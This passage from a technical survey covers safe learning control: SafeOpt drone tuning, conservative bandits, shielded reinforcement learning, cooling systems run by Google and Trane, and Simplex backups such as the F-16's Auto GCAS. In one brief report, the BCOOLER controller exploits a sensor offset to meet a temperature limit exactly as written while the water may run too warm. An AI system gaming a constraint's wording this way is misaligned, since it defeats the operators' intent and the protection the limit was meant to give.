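
The second flight extends the certified range from 0.01 to 0.04, partly because the score rose and the model predicts that it will keep rising for a while. If the second flight had scored only 3, the bound at 0.02 would have dropped to −1.5 and the range would not have grown.

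The program chooses the setting for its next flight from two groups of certified settings. One contains every setting that could still be the best, and the other contains those that could enlarge the certified set if they scored well. The program picks the setting with the widest confidence interval across both groups. Early on, that setting is usually at the edge of the certified set.

### Thirty flights without a violation

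The program ran 30 trials, and none fell below the threshold. The first three stayed close to the starting gains. Later trials spread out over the safe region in coarse steps, and the last ones concentrated around the best gains. Berkenkamp and colleagues show the improvement as flight paths and give no percentage. The starting controller responded poorly, while the tuned one moved the quadrotor to the target quickly and smoothly.

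The real drone completed all 30 flights without a failure, but 30 flights are too few to reveal much about rare failures. Even if the model is exactly right, the true score has about a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below a lower bound set at two standard deviations. If every trial had carried that much risk, and the errors were independent, the chance of 30 flights without a failure would have been only about a half. Most trials were probably well inside the safety limit, so the actual risk was lower, but nobody measured it.

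A stronger guarantee needs a wider margin. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ their extended version of SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting, and that after finitely many trials it comes within a chosen error $\epsilon$ of the best setting it can safely reach. In place of the fixed 2, the proof multiplies the standard deviation by

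$$B + 4\sigma_\omega\sqrt{\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\sigma_\omega$ measures the noise and $\gamma$ how much the trials so far could have revealed. $B$ is an upper limit on how irregular the true score function is, and an engineer with a new drone has no direct way to find it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the 30 flights, which used the simpler margin.

The extended version also separates safety from performance. A controller with high gains can score well by following its target closely on average, yet still overshoot or exceed the motors' limits. The program therefore fits a separate model to each constraint, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during the flight, and certifies a setting only if every constraint's lower bound is acceptable.

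### Settings beyond an unsafe gap

SafeOpt can cross a dip in performance, whereas a method that only climbs uphill would stay at a local maximum. In a one-dimensional example in the quadrotor paper, it had found a local maximum after five trials and reached the global one after 13, though performance was above the threshold at every setting along the way.

Suppose instead that settings up to 0.06 from the start are safe, those between 0.06 and 0.08 make the drone unstable, and the best setting of all is at 0.10. The program will never try it. The reason is clearest in the version of SafeOpt that assumes a maximum rate $L$ at which the safety score can change with the setting. If a tested setting has a safety score $g$, known to within $\epsilon$, the program can certify everything within a distance of

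$$\frac{g - \epsilon}{L}.$$

If the gap begins at distance $d$ from the tested setting, $g$ can be at most $Ld$, because the score is zero where the gap begins. The certified distance is at most $d - \epsilon/L$, which falls short of the gap. Testing settings closer to the gap doesn't help, because their scores are lower too.

This is why the theorem guarantees only the best setting that can be reached safely from the start. With two gains, there may be a safe path around the gap. Otherwise, an engineer who knows a safe setting on the far side can add it to the starting set. Without that knowledge, the program could find the better setting only by testing a setting without evidence that it is safe.

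### The price of caution in a bandit problem

SafeOpt's theorem doesn't quantify how much caution reduces performance during the search. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) does this for a simpler problem. Its example is a company that wants to try new versions of its website but must never fall more than 10 per cent behind the revenue its current version would have earned.

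They model this as a multi-armed bandit, in which a program repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average it doesn't know. The current website is the default arm, with average reward $\mu_0$, and there are $K$ alternatives. If $m_s$ is the average reward of the arm chosen in round $s$, the program must satisfy this constraint after every round $t$:

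$$m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_t \;\ge\; t\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0.$$

The difference between the two sides is a budget. Each play of the default adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and a trial that yields no reward subtracts $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each default play adds 0.1 of the default's usual reward and a trial with no reward subtracts 0.9, so the program has to play the default nine times before its first trial. In general it needs $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ default plays first, or 19 for a 5 per cent limit and 99 for a 1 per cent limit.

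Conservative UCB, an algorithm by Wu and colleagues, modifies a standard bandit method that always plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Before each trial, Conservative UCB calculates the budget that would remain if every alternative, including those already played, earned only its lower confidence bound. If that budget is negative, it plays the default.

Much of the initial loss occurs because the program doesn't yet know what the alternatives earn. In their simulations the default earned 0.5 on average, one alternative earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the required average is 0.45. Playing an alternative that earns 0.4 really takes 0.05 from the budget, which a single play of the default restores, and playing the one that earns 0.6 adds to the budget. But until the program has data, it has to count every alternative as earning nothing, which takes 0.45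 from the budget per trial.

This phase can be long. The 0.6 arm's lower bound would stay at zero for about its first 140 plays, using the simpler of the paper's two margin-of-error formulas and the confidence level from the simulations. With nine default plays for each of those, the best alternative alone would require about 1,260 default plays.

The usual measure of the total cost is regret, the amount by which the program's expected reward falls short of always playing the best arm. After $n$ rounds, Conservative UCB's regret is with high probability at most of the order

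$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The first term is the regret of the standard method without a constraint, and the second is the price of caution. Leaving out $L$ and constant factors, the terms for the simulated problem are 200 and 80 after 10,000 rounds, and 2,000 and 80 after a million. The constraint matters a great deal at first and very little later. Tightening the limit from 10 to 1 per cent raises the second term from 80 to 800.

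Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid a penalty of the order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ in the worst case, so only the logarithmic factor could be improved. A cruder strategy, which plays the default until it has built up enough margin for all later exploration, multiplies the whole regret by roughly $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$. In the simulations, Conservative UCB with $\alpha = 0.1$ eventually did almost as well as the unconstrained method. A competing algorithm had lower regret because it enforced the limit only over the whole run and broke it in the early rounds.

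*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to problems where rewards depend linearly on circumstances. In this setting, the reward lost to caution no longer grows with time. It is also smaller when the default is close to the best option, since playing the default then loses little.

The constraint applies to a running total, so good results from earlier trials can offset a failed one. This works for revenue or a building's energy bill, where operators also tend to start with tight limits, but not for a quadrotor, because no number of good flights makes up for a crash.

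### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

SafeOpt and conservative bandits both collect their own data. An engineer may instead have only the logs of an old policy and no permission to experiment. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes addressed this case in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019).

The method counts how often each action occurs in each state of the log. Where the count falls below a threshold, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action, and only the probabilities of the other actions are optimised. Suppose that in one state the old policy brakes with probability 0.7, holds its speed with probability 0.2 and accelerates with probability 0.1. For that state, the log contains 500 cases of braking, 150 of holding and 8 of accelerating, and the threshold is 50. The new policy must still accelerate with probability 0.1, but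 it can assign the remaining 0.9 to whichever of the other two actions looks better from the data.

The new policy keeps taking the least understood action at the old rate because the old policy's overall performance already includes the results of doing so, while eight cases are too few to predict what a different rate would do. The main theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy performs at least as well as the old one, up to an error term. That term is inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold, so making the threshold four times as high halves the error term but also leaves more of the old policy unchanged. The guarantee covers average return, so if the old policy did something dangerous in rare cases, the new one may well do it too.

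A shield can apply a similar idea while the controller runs. The shield in Zoon's *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) compares each proposed action with the one a safe initial policy would choose, and accepts it only if it falls within a range around that choice. The range depends on how safe the current situation is. In a driving simulator, the shielded car had no collisions during or after training and drove about as efficiently as an unshielded one. Both test scenarios were simple, using a straight road with or without other traffic.

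### Starting from a backup controller

A safe starting point can also be a backup controller that can always return the system to safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) assume a simple linear backup controller and a region of states that the system, once inside, never leaves while the backup is in control. The learned controller may take the system outside this region as long as the backup could bring it back.

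The shield works like the implicit switching filter in the docking study, except that it predicts the system's motion with Gaussian processes learned from data. The predictions are ellipsoids that grow as uncertainty builds up. The shield permits an action if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the backup's region.

Most of the experiments allowed a risk of 0.001 per cent per step, which corresponds to a margin of about 4.3 standard deviations, compared with 2 for the quadrotor. Checking such a small risk by simulating random outcomes would be slow, because each check would take about 460,000 simulated runs by the formula Goodall and Belardinelli quote (they give 46,000). Their calculation takes no longer for a small risk than for a large one.

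They compared the shield with two methods that use the system's exact dynamics, and with others that limit only an expected cost, including PPO-Lag, a version of PPO that adjusts its penalty for violations during training. The table gives average returns over five runs for half of the ten tasks.

| Task | Recovery shield | Better of the two methods with known dynamics | PPO-Lag | Safety probability of PPO-Lag |
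|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, target speed | 30.7 | 65.1 | 171.0 | 81% |
| Car on a hill | 91.3 | 85.1 | 73.2 | 88% |
| Obstacle, second layout | 22.9 | 20.2 | 34.2 | 0% |
| Obstacle, fourth layout | 15.5 | 11.3 | 33.4 | 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 624 | 0% |

At the end of training, the recovery shield and both methods with known dynamics had no measured violations in any task. Among methods with no measured violations, the recovery shield had the highest return in five tasks and tied for it in two more. Some of these leads are small compared with the variation between runs. In the second obstacle layout, the standard error was 5.8 for the recovery shield and 13.9 for the safe method closest to it in return.

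Goodall and Belardinelli report, however, temporary violations early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data to produce calibrated uncertainty estimates. The proof assumes that these estimates are already calibrated, so the guarantee is weakest when a new controller is most likely to do something dangerous.

The hopping robot had the opposite problem. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never acted. The backup controller kept the robot upright for the full 1,000 steps and earned the reward for staying healthy. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the small size of the region they could verify for the backup.

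### Learning the backup or the safe region

Many systems have no backup controller with a verified region. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) therefore trains the backup alongside the main policy. The backup is trained only to minimise the probability of ever breaking a rule. The shield allows an action if the risk of taking it and then following the backup is below a limit for that step.

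The limits for each step add up to no more than the total risk the engineer accepts. This solves the problem with the drone's thresholds, which limited the risk of each step but not the risk of the whole flight. But it is strict. The earlier example had four steps, a total limit of 0.1, and an action B with a risk of 0.1. Dividing the total evenly allows 0.025 per step, so the shield would never allow B, even though taking it once would be acceptable.

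RECREG has three modes. One uses exact transition probabilities and guarantees safety from the start of training. The other two estimate either the probabilities or the risk from data. The safety theorem requires every starting state to be safe under the backup policy and the shield's risk estimates to be correct. Neither condition is certain to hold while the backup policy and the risk estimates are still untrained. In small environments, the results agreed with the theory. In larger ones, where RECREG used a neural network to predict future states, Goodall and Belardinelli claim that it reliably reduces violations, which is weaker than preventing them.

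Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, learn the safe region instead. They point out that a recovery controller or an emergency reset is unrealistic for many physical systems. Their program starts from a small set of states that the engineer believes are safe and recalculates the set as data arrive. A state belongs to the set if some sequence of decisions keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The program estimates this probability by treating the transition probabilities as weighted sums of known features and using the cautious end of its confidence interval for the weights.

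The guarantee covers $N$ steps at a time. With $N = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a run of 1,000 steps contains 50 such periods, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe throughout is only $0.99^{50}$, about 61 per cent.

The proof also doesn't cover the whole procedure. It applies to a set chosen in advance and requires separately collected data for each of the $N$ steps of the calculation. In practice, the program reuses the same data to search for a set and then to update it repeatedly. Hashimoto and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't certify this loop without a further argument.

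### If the first setting is unsafe or the world isn't smooth

All of these methods need some information from outside their own data to start. For the quadrotor, the researchers could easily check that the starting gains were safe by flying them and watching. The program couldn't have established this alone. With the published values for noise and prior uncertainty, one flight at the starting gains leaves a confidence band of about ±9 per cent of the initial cost. The intended margin above the threshold was only about 5 per cent, so the formula wouldn't have certified even the setting the drone had just flown.

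A verified backup controller is harder to obtain. Goodall and Belardinelli designed the hopping robot's backup from a linear approximation of the simulator's equations of motion. The shield learns the dynamics from data, but this backup came from the kind of model that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

The program can extend its certified range beyond the starting point only by assuming that similar settings behave similarly, and how far it extends depends directly on the length-scale. In the worked example, the first flight certified settings within 0.019 of the starting point. If the engineer had assumed a length-scale of 0.1 instead of 0.05, the same flight would have certified settings up to 0.038 away, with no additional evidence. If the drone became unstable 0.03 away, the program could choose an unstable setting while counting it as safe.

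Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend cautious values, with short length-scales and generous allowances for noise, and accept that the search then takes longer. With two gains, halving the length-scale cuts the area each flight certifies as safe to about a quarter, so covering the same region takes roughly four times as many flights. Cautious values help against steep slopes, but they can't rule out a sudden jump, such as when a motor reaches its limit or a foot hits the ground, because the model assumes that jumps don't happen. The 30 flights without a violation are some evidence that this drone's performance changed smoothly enough near its starting gains, but nobody varied the length-scale to see when violations would begin.

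A drone's response also changes with its battery and the weather, so a setting certified on a calm day may be unsafe in wind. Berkenkamp and colleagues add such influences to the model as context, so that a flight with a full battery counts only partly as evidence about a flight with a weak one. This works for influences that the engineer thought to measure. An unmeasured one, such as a worn propeller, is more dangerous in the version of SafeOpt with the proof, because that version never widens its confidence intervals or removes a setting from the certified set. The version that flew the quadrotor recalculates the set after each trial and can remove settings from it, though old measurements still count as much as new ones.

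Wu and colleagues also consider alternatives whose rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. Their method still keeps revenue above the limit, but the penalty for caution scales with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, compared with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ when rewards are stable. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\mu_0 = 0.5$, that factor rises from 20 to 400. They leave open whether a better algorithm could lower it. The result still requires the default to earn the same reward in every round.

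## Cooling data centres and commercial buildings: optimising inside narrow limits

In 2018, Google put a learned system in charge of cooling several of its data centres. Google and DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company, let the system adjust the cooling plant directly, but only within a range they had deliberately kept narrow. People decided whether to widen that range, whereas the quadrotor's program widened its own safe range by following a formula.

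A cooling plant suits this approach because it already has a working controller. Its hand-written rules use more energy than necessary but keep the servers cool enough, so engineers have a record of safe operation to start from and a fallback if the learned system fails.

### From advice to control

Two years earlier, the companies had built a system that only recommended settings, which operators checked and applied themselves. DeepMind reported that the system reduced Google's cooling bill by 40 per cent. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues later criticised the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

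*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked for similar savings without the manual work. Direct control by the AI removed the person who had checked every change, so other safeguards had to replace that check.

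### One five-minute cycle

Every five minutes, the system sends readings from thousands of sensors to a program in the cloud, whose neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program considers billions of possible actions and discards those it has little confidence in and those that break the operators' safety constraints. It picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own constraints before carrying it out.

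The cloud program removes unsafe actions before it chooses one, as a pre-shield does, and the local system checks the chosen action, as a post-shield does. The local check can therefore catch an unsafe action caused by a software error in the cloud, but neither check enforces a limit that nobody wrote down.

The confidence filter and the double check are two of eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao list. While the system is running, the companies also monitor it continuously for violations and keep the cloud program and the plant in constant communication. If the system breaks a constraint, it automatically gives up control and the plant moves to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. The ordinary rules remain available as a backup, and operators can override any action or leave AI control at any time.

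The automatic handover happens only after a violation, so it protects the servers only if the limits lie well short of the point where damage begins. Gamble and Gao give no figures for the limits, the confidence threshold or how often the ordinary rules took over, so outsiders cannot judge the size of that margin.

### From 12 to 30 per cent

Gamble and Gao measure savings in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. The system used 12 per cent less electricity per ton than the historical baseline at launch, and about 30 per cent less after nine months. A plant that used 0.50 kilowatts per ton under its old rules would have dropped to 0.44 at launch and about 0.35 after nine months.

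By the companies' account, the savings rose while the limits stayed narrow, and they credit the improvement to more data. They also write that the limits "will also be expanded as the technology matures", but they give no date and no test that the system would have to pass first.

The figures are also the companies' own, and the weather may explain part of the rise. One operator said the system had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Dividing energy use by the amount of cooling adjusts for a busier data centre but not for colder air outside. Gamble and Gao don't mention correcting for the season.

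### Two buildings with Trane

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system, BCOOLER, in far more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, which supplies building management systems. The two test sites were a university plant that cools several campus buildings and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

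At each site, BCOOLER controlled a chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the air in the buildings. Hand-written rules called the sequence of operations normally determine which machines run and the setpoint for each one, a target such as a water temperature. BCOOLER made these decisions instead. Every five minutes, it used 50 measurements to set 12 values, including the temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps.

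### Commands and their consequences

Luo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of constraint. An action constraint limits the command itself. At one site, for example, a chiller's setpoint had to stay between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C). The program can guarantee this by checking each command against these limits before sending it. However, a permitted command can still leave the water too warm on a hot afternoon.

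An observation constraint limits future sensor readings. For example, the supply water must not exceed 45°F over the next 15 minutes. The water tank also had such a constraint, but because the limits on its flow were known, a program could convert the constraint into a list of allowed valve settings. Luo and colleagues had neither a simulator of their plants nor known limits of this kind, so they had to predict the readings.

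BCOOLER uses ten neural networks, trained on the same records but from different random starting points. For each candidate action, they predict the energy use and the highest or lowest value of every constrained reading. If $\mu$ is the average prediction for a reading, $\sigma$ the standard deviation across the networks and $u$ the upper limit, the program keeps an action only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u.$$

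In the trials $\alpha$ was 1. Suppose the program is choosing a chiller setpoint and the limit on the supply water is 45°F.

| Setpoint | Predicted highest reading | σ | Value compared with 45°F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53°F | – | – | – | Breaks the action constraint |
| 46°F | 44.8°F | 0.5°F | 45.3°F | Rejected |
| 45°F | 44.4°F | 0.3°F | 44.7°F | Allowed |
| 44°F | 43.5°F | 0.2°F | 43.7°F | Allowed |

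If warmer water takes less energy to produce, the program picks 45°F. If further data then reduce the networks' disagreement about 46°F to 0.1°F, the value compared with the limit falls to 44.9°F, and the program may use the more efficient 46°F setpoint although nobody has changed the limit. Google's confidence filter could have had the same effect, which would explain how more data raised the savings while the limits stayed the same. The filter is in effect a conservative starting rule that loosens automatically, within an outer limit that only people can change.

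A margin of one standard deviation is small. If $\sigma$ correctly described the prediction errors and they were normally distributed, an action that barely passed would break the limit about 16 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for the quadrotor's margin. But $\sigma$ measures only how much the networks disagree, and because they all learned from the same records, they can all make the same mistake. Luo and colleagues claim that BCOOLER respects the observation constraints if its predictions are right, and the building managers accepted occasional small violations. In the trials it satisfied these constraints most of the time, about as often as the ordinary rules did.

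Once the filters have run, BCOOLER usually takes the action with the lowest predicted energy use plus a penalty for uncertainty. About 5 per cent of the time, or 14 times a day, it explores instead and gives uncertain actions a bonus. Unlike Brorholt and colleagues' controller, it explores only among actions that have passed every constraint.

Control returns to the sequence of operations if no action passes, if BCOOLER breaks a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if staff on either side become uncomfortable with its choices. This handover can happen automatically, but someone has to flip a switch to put BCOOLER back in control.

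### Is this reinforcement learning?

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning but not Google's data-centre system, because no public primary source establishes that the system was more than predictive control. In predictive control, a program forecasts the results of possible actions and picks the best. Gamble and Gao describe the data-centre system this way and never mention reinforcement learning.

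Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, which is some evidence on the other side, though they don't specify which parts the two share. The distinction is small in any case, because BCOOLER also forecasts only 15 minutes ahead and searches for the action that will use the least energy. Luo and colleagues call this a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, because the program retrains its networks every day on the results of its own decisions. The label makes little difference to safety, since both systems apply the written constraints during the search, regardless of how the networks learned.

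### Writing down what the operators knew

The building managers could recognise a problem when they saw one, but they had never had to list every such problem in advance in a form that a machine could check. After many discussions, the list had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. One constraint capped a temperature at a value that the program had to calculate from six other values, some measured and some chosen by the managers.

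The first versions of the list were often too strict. Sometimes the constraints contradicted each other and left the program with no permitted action, and sometimes they forbade too much. The researchers regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with the actions taken under the sequence of operations. Several times they found an action that BCOOLER would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. They then worked with Trane to relax the constraint.

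People widened the limits in these buildings with good evidence, because the plant had already run that way without harm. But the comparison can't reveal a constraint missing from the list. If the ordinary rules never lead to a certain dangerous action, nobody has a reason to prohibit it until BCOOLER tries it.

Some constraints also covered a longer period than the predictions did. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the program had to check that the others could cope for that long. A 15-minute forecast is too short for this check, just as a two-second lookahead was too short for the tank's valve. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote rules by hand to decide how many chillers to run, instead of leaving that decision to the networks.

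Even a correctly written constraint depends on the accuracy of its sensor. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which gave exactly 45°F on the main sensor. This saved energy and obeyed the constraint as written. But if the main sensor was wrong, the water was 2°F too warm. A controller that pushes up to a limit will save energy by using such an error, while a cautious rule would not.

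### Safe records that taught the wrong lesson

The months of records left by the sequence of operations were poor training data, because the sequence always reacted to the same conditions in the same way and many settings never changed. The networks could predict energy use in those records well from the weather and the load alone, so they learned to ignore the actions.

A controller has a serious fault if its predicted temperature is the same whatever the chiller does. The filter for observation constraints then accepts all setpoints or rejects them all, so it provides no protection. A record of safe operation can justify a starting range, but it contains little information about what would happen outside it.

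An ordinary test of prediction accuracy didn't reveal the problem, so Luo and colleagues wrote dozens of tests based on what engineers knew about the plant. One test changed a chiller's setpoint by half a degree and checked whether the predicted energy use changed by about the right amount. These tests became the main criterion for deciding whether to install a new model. They also cut the number of measurements from 176 to 50 and trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

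Engineers can also build such knowledge into the model. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recommends forcing certain relationships to run in one direction, so that a greater heat load, for example, can never lower the predicted cooling power. This prevents the model from learning coincidental patterns in the records that could lead to unsafe recommendations.

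### How the trials measured savings

BCOOLER and the sequence of operations took turns running each plant, one day at a time, for three months. The researchers left out the two hours after each handover, because the previous controller's decisions still affected the plant. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each by the time the plant spent in that group. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other.

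These figures also come from the companies involved, but the method is much stronger than Google's comparison with a historical baseline. The comparison was also demanding, because engineers had tuned the sequence of operations before the trials. As in the data centres, the savings grew over time. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. They don't claim to know which mattered most, which is a reason for caution about Google's simpler explanation.

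BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low load, when the machines had spare capacity, so its average saving depends on the season. If it saved 15 per cent in cool hours and 4 per cent in hot ones, the average would be 10.6 per cent when 60 per cent of the hours are cool, but 5.1 per cent in a summer when only 10 per cent are. The trials ran between the hot and cold seasons, and savings over a full year in a hot climate might well have been smaller.

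Many other field trials control only a few rooms and report the savings for those rooms alone, a flaw that these trials mostly avoid. In a simulated example from *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026), a program lowered the temperature in one part of a heated building and saved $1.83 there over five days. But heat flowed in from the area next to it, where heating costs rose by $1.21, so the building as a whole saved only 62 cents. Of 80 papers on trials in commercial buildings, 46 described trials that controlled only part of the building, and none of those explicitly corrected for this effect.

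BCOOLER ran the central plant, so heat moving between rooms wasn't a problem. But the savings cover only the plant's energy use. If warmer water made fans elsewhere in the buildings use more energy, the overall saving would be smaller.

### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Learned cooling has since reached other working data centres. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on existing records and tested it in a production data centre for 2,000 hours in total. They report energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent in the cooling system, with no violations of the safety or operating constraints. This is encouraging, but 2,000 hours is only about 83 days, which is too short to learn much about a fault that occurs once a year.

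In March 2026 the cooling software company Phaidra (2026) announced results from data centres with liquid-cooled AI chips. When a large computing job starts, the chips can go from idle to full power within seconds, but an ordinary controller responds only once the coolant warms up, three to five minutes late. Operators therefore keep everything colder than necessary. Phaidra's learned controller instead monitors the power supply to the racks and responds in under ten seconds. The company reports that it reduced temperature overshoot by 75 to 80 per cent compared with a well-tuned ordinary controller, and that it is extending the system across the liquid-cooled data centres of the cloud provider CoreWeave. It argues that smaller spikes let operators safely run warmer water. Better control would then allow a wider operating limit, though so far only the company's press release supports the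 claim.

Such deployments are still unusual. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) says the use of these controllers in production-scale data centres is at an early stage. It cites industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trust AI decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024, and attributes the decline mostly to worries about new points of failure and decisions that nobody can explain.

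Their remedy is to test controllers in a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep matched to the real plant. In the twin, the best controller used 4.09 per cent less energy than the standard rules and always kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C. The twin's predictions of the plant's total power were off by 1.86 per cent on average. That error is large compared with the saving, although some of it probably cancels out when the same twin evaluates both controllers.

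*LC-Opt* (2025) sets out a more gradual plan. Engineers first develop the controller and its safety checks in simulation, then test it with real hardware. The controller then runs in "shadow mode", where it computes commands from a working data centre's live data, but these are only logged for comparison with the existing controller's commands. After that, it takes over in phases.

Shadow mode is about as conservative as a starting rule can be, since it permits no actions at all. It can catch a command that breaks an action constraint. It helps much less with observation constraints, because the old controller keeps running the plant and nobody sees how the new commands would have affected the temperature.

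## Military aircraft: a simple backup that takes over from a complex controller

When a learned cooling system fails, the plant can return to its ordinary rules over several minutes. A fighter diving towards the ground has only seconds, so engineers have to work out the last moment at which a backup controller can take over and still save the aircraft.

### The Simplex architecture

*Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) described what is now known as the Simplex architecture, a general way to combine two such controllers. The complex controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup performs worse but is simple enough to verify. A monitor lets the complex controller run until one of its commands could take the system into a state the backup can't recover from, and then switches to the backup. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes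 the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of the other.

Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast, complicated sorting program may contain errors, but another program can check that its output is in order and that no items are missing. If the check fails, a slow but proven method sorts the list instead. The user always gets a sorted list, and only the check and the slow method have to be proved correct.

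An aircraft can't repeat a failed manoeuvre, so its monitor must check each command before the aircraft carries it out. This makes the monitor a post-shield with a complete second controller as its fallback, like the switching filters in the docking study.

The standards organisation ASTM International first published F3269, its standard for this arrangement in aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Under the standard, engineers should define the limits the aircraft must stay within and make the monitor switch early enough for the backup to keep the aircraft within them. Engineers must develop the monitor, the switch and the backup as rigorously as the hazard requires, but they can develop the complex controller less rigorously.

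### The last moment to switch

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, show how to find the switching point for a small simulated rover that a neural network steers between obstacles. The backup starts by braking as hard as it can. Its recoverable region is the set of states from which it is certain to keep the rover safe:

$$l \ge d_{\text{safe}} + \frac{v^2}{2a} + \epsilon.$$

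Here $l$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, $v$ the rover's speed and $a$ its maximum braking rate, so the middle term is the braking distance. The rover must stop at least $d_{\text{safe}}$ from the obstacle, and $\epsilon$ allows for parts of an obstacle that stick out between two sensors' lines of sight.

At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. With $d_{\text{safe}}$ at 0.2 metres and $\epsilon$ at 0.01, the nearest obstacle must be at least 0.41 metres away. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the rover covers 0.08 metres in that time. If the rover is driving straight at an obstacle, the monitor therefore switches to the backup when the obstacle is less than 0.49 metres away.

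Whether the monitor switches to the backup also depends on the network's command. At 0.4 metres per second and 0.33 metres from an obstacle, the rover is allowed to hold its speed. If the network commands full acceleration instead, the rover would be too fast and too close to the obstacle one step later, so the monitor switches.

If the rover's motion is predictable, the monitor can make this check by simulating one step. If not, it can compute every possible next state and switch if any lies outside the recoverable region. Engineers can also shrink the region in advance by the largest change possible in one step, which simplifies the check but causes earlier switches.

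A recoverable region can be much smaller than the winning region of the water tank's shield, because the rover's monitor checks only what its one backup would do. A rover 0.45 metres from an obstacle at full speed might be able to steer around it, but the monitor still switches because the backup only brakes. A more capable backup would let the network stay in control longer, but it would also be harder to verify.

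### Pulling an F-16 up before it hits the ground

In autumn 2014, the US Air Force began to equip F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), as Doby (2014) reported in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*. Auto GCAS follows the Simplex pattern, but the complex controller is a human pilot, who may become disoriented at night or lose consciousness in a hard turn.

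In *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, describes how the system works. A computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, including the delay before the aircraft responds, the recovery itself and the climb afterwards. In the recovery, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

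The computer compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. It divides the area ahead into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band, so it treats a peak slightly to one side as if it were directly in the way. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the autopilot carries out the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

A simplified calculation for flat ground shows how much the last safe moment varies. If the aircraft keeps a constant speed $v$ in a dive at angle $\theta$, begins to pull up after $t$ seconds and pulls $n$ g, it loses a height of

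$$vt\sin\theta + \frac{v^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\theta}{n-1}.$$

The table uses a speed of 250 metres per second, a delay of one second and a 5 g pull.

| Dive angle | Height lost before the pull | Height lost during the pull | Lowest height for a recovery | Extra height for a 1.5-second margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 65 m | 54 m | 119 m | 97 m |
| 30° | 125 m | 210 m | 335 m | 188 m |
| 60° | 217 m | 750 m | 967 m | 325 m |

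A fixed minimum height of 1,000 metres would be about right for the steepest dive but would interrupt much harmless low flying. The test team therefore measured its margins in time, using the available reaction time, which is how much longer the recovery could have been delayed and still succeeded.

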